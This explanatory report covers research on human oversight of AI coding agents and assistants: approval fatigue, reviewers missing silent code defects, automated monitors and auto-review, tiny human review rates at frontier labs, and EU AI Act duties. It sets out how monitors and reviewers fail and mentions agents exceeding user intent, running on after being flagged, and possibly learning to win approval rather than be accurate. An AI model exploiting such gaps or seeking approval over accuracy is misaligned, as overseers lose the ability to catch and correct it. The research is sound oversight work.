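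The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, so a developer at work might refuse more often. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

Anthropic's records of real use are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic advises users to review actions themselves when the stakes are high, so manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work.

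### Checks that cannot reveal the error

Reviewers of finished work can fail even when they are trying. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed its automatic tests, and one with a defect that the tests did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

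Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of these they did not realise what it meant.

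One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A reviewer who does not think of refunds can study correct-looking output for a long time without finding the error, so an alert to pay attention would not help much.

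Programming skill seems to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who had used agents more were no better at finding defects.

After the first round, participants learned how their programs had performed. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were more often relevant. This agrees with the laboratory finding that planted events work well when people receive feedback. However, everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. One participant said the results had suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Two-thirds of the agent's programs contained a defect, so suspicion was more useful here than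 it would be in most jobs.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

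These experiments lasted a few hours at most. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with a university statistics course. Each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and wrote comments on how it should have behaved. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for the tutors to follow live.

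The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to establish their quality first. The opportunity cost model would predict low effort here, since the tutors got little in return for careful reading.

In week 9 the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions. They also let tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and receive comments on their own feedback. Tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, but remained unsure whether their reviews mattered. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. The researchers did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they found, so the study is evidence about what makes the job unpleasant but not about how well people do it.

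Tutors also lacked an agreed standard for what counts as an error. One noticed that something they had criticised the assistant for in one conversation seemed right in another. Without such a standard, nobody can calculate a hit rate. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave.

Reading everything is an unattractive alternative. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

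### How little reaches human reviewers

At the companies that develop the most capable AI, agents now do much of the research and programming, and other AI systems monitor them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate that human staff review less than 0.01% of this activity. The paper comes from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

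The estimate for Anthropic comes from three published figures. Its monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' work, or about 100,000 a week, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged cases, and people then review about 50 a week, or at most 0.0001% of all transcripts. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work goes to further review.

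A small share is not necessarily a problem if the monitors pass on the right cases, but a reviewer cannot catch problems that are never passed on. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of serious problems, an AI filter passes on 90% of those, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the rest. Only about 65% of the problems would then lead to action. If the monitor and the reviewer each checked everything, with the same detection rates and independent misses, together they would catch 98%.

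Companies have begun to test the automated monitors that check AI agents, but not the human reviewers. Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work to test Anthropic's auto mode, and ran a similar exercise on OpenAI's equivalent. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

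Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant known flaws in their agents' activity and report the share that neither monitors nor people catch. They cite threat image projection and laboratory proficiency testing as precedents. Read literally, this measure would count a flaw as caught when a monitor flagged it, even if the reviewer then dismissed the flag. Companies would therefore need to report reviewers' misses separately, and perhaps plant some flaws directly among the cases that reviewers receive.

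Planted cases accumulate slowly because there are few human reviews. To measure a miss rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, a company would need about 80 planted cases. With 50 reviews a week, 10% of them planted, that would take 16 weeks. At 4%, the upper end of the usual rate at airports, it would take 40 weeks.

Planting more cases would be faster but make reviewers more likely to expect them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work. A good score would therefore be only weak reassurance, though a poor one would still be worrying.

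They also propose measuring the time from an agent's action to a human remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flagged cases would take nearly two years to clear, although a company would presumably add staff in an emergency.

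### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. Users must do their own work while guarding against the agent's errors, and each request for approval interrupts that work. The agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users respond by approving quickly and judging the agent's work by how it looks. Meanwhile, their skills fade from disuse, as Bainbridge warned.

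The paper adds a step that she did not foresee. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could make agents better at winning approval without making their work more accurate.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people approve dangerous actions and, more weakly, the claim that they get worse during a session. The evidence for lost skill comes mainly from studies of other tasks and from people's own accounts. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present no measurements of it.

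One paper recommends combining several remedies. Supervisors would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, review related actions together, and explicitly verify any action with serious consequences. Employers would require breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly work without AI. They would also plant known errors, and missing one could lead to a break, a rotation or retraining. The paper warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start focusing on their scores instead of on supervising well.

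Most of these remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, where some have had mixed results. Recording a first judgement, for example, did not make physicians more accurate in the heart-sound experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in advance. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. The finding that experienced users of agents were no better at spotting silent defects somewhat supports their view, but with 36 participants the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from experience.

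### The case for fewer approvals

Companies that make coding agents have responded to approval fatigue differently, by asking people for approval less often. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the programming tool Cursor, argue in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that asking too often is itself a safety problem, because people stop reading carefully. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's alternative for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works freely within a restricted area, and a separate agent reviews any action that would cross the boundary. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of the actions it sees, so high approval rates are not unique to tired humans.

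Fewer requests should also make each one more informative. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and that an automated check blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Anthropic reported the 0.4% rate for its own employees' work in March. About 18% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. A person who reviewed only blocked actions would therefore see a dangerous one in about every five or six, instead of one in 1,000, and would have much more reason to read carefully.

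Auto mode usually sends the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The program returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and clear limits on what an agent may do without permission. The evidence on single commands favours the companies, because people caught so few problems that removing most permission requests would let few more through. But nobody has shown that people use the time they save to supervise more important decisions, or that they will still have the skill to do so after years of delegating the work.

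### What has been tried with agents

Researchers have mostly used injected events to measure detection. Anthropic planted one command in each session, and testers had no further chance to improve. Dissanayake and colleagues gave feedback on planted defects and saw a large gain, but they had no comparison group. Neither study planted errors in people's ordinary work for weeks or months, as an employer would.

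Limited watches remain a proposal. None of the studies described here compared people with and without breaks or rotation. If the fall in refusals after 50 requests is real, limiting watches by the number of approvals would make more sense than limiting them by time. A relief supervisor would also have to learn what the agent had already done and what its user had allowed.

Adaptive automation is already in use in a simple form. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check has blocked a certain number of actions, regardless of whether the user is paying attention. Some users also choose to review more closely when the stakes rise. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. OpenAI has a similar policy for its own agents, which lets developers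 move quickly on low-risk actions and makes higher-risk ones explicit. These are sensible ways to use limited attention, but neither company has published a test of whether people who rarely review actions catch more problems when they do.

Independent alerts have the most evidence, but it is mixed. Auto mode did much better than people on clearly dangerous commands. In March, however, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them later, so the sample left out mistakes nobody noticed. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

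AI can also check finished work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to OpenAI's code. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive, but this doesn't measure how many errors it finds. The reviewer and the agent that writes the code are also part of the same model, which makes them more likely to miss the same errors.

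Attention alerts look less promising for this work. In the programming experiment, neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished the people who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for the others. An alert triggered by an idle keyboard might therefore interrupt people who were thinking carefully.

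### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

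These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Whether they apply depends on what a system is used for, so many coding agents will fall outside them. Faas and colleagues note that they may cover AI that helps to grade or assess students.

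McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how companies should comply with the rule or how regulators will enforce it. The Act sets no minimum hit rate, maximum watch period or test of attention, whereas EU aviation rules specify how many minutes baggage screeners may screen before stopping. Research gives regulators little basis for such limits. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for achieving it.

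A company could therefore appoint a trained supervisor with the authority to stop the system and still not know whether that person would notice a failure. Planting errors could provide some evidence, at least where experts agree on what counts as an error. To test whether a supervisor notices when a learning assistant gives away too much of an answer, the company would first have to decide how much the assistant may reveal.
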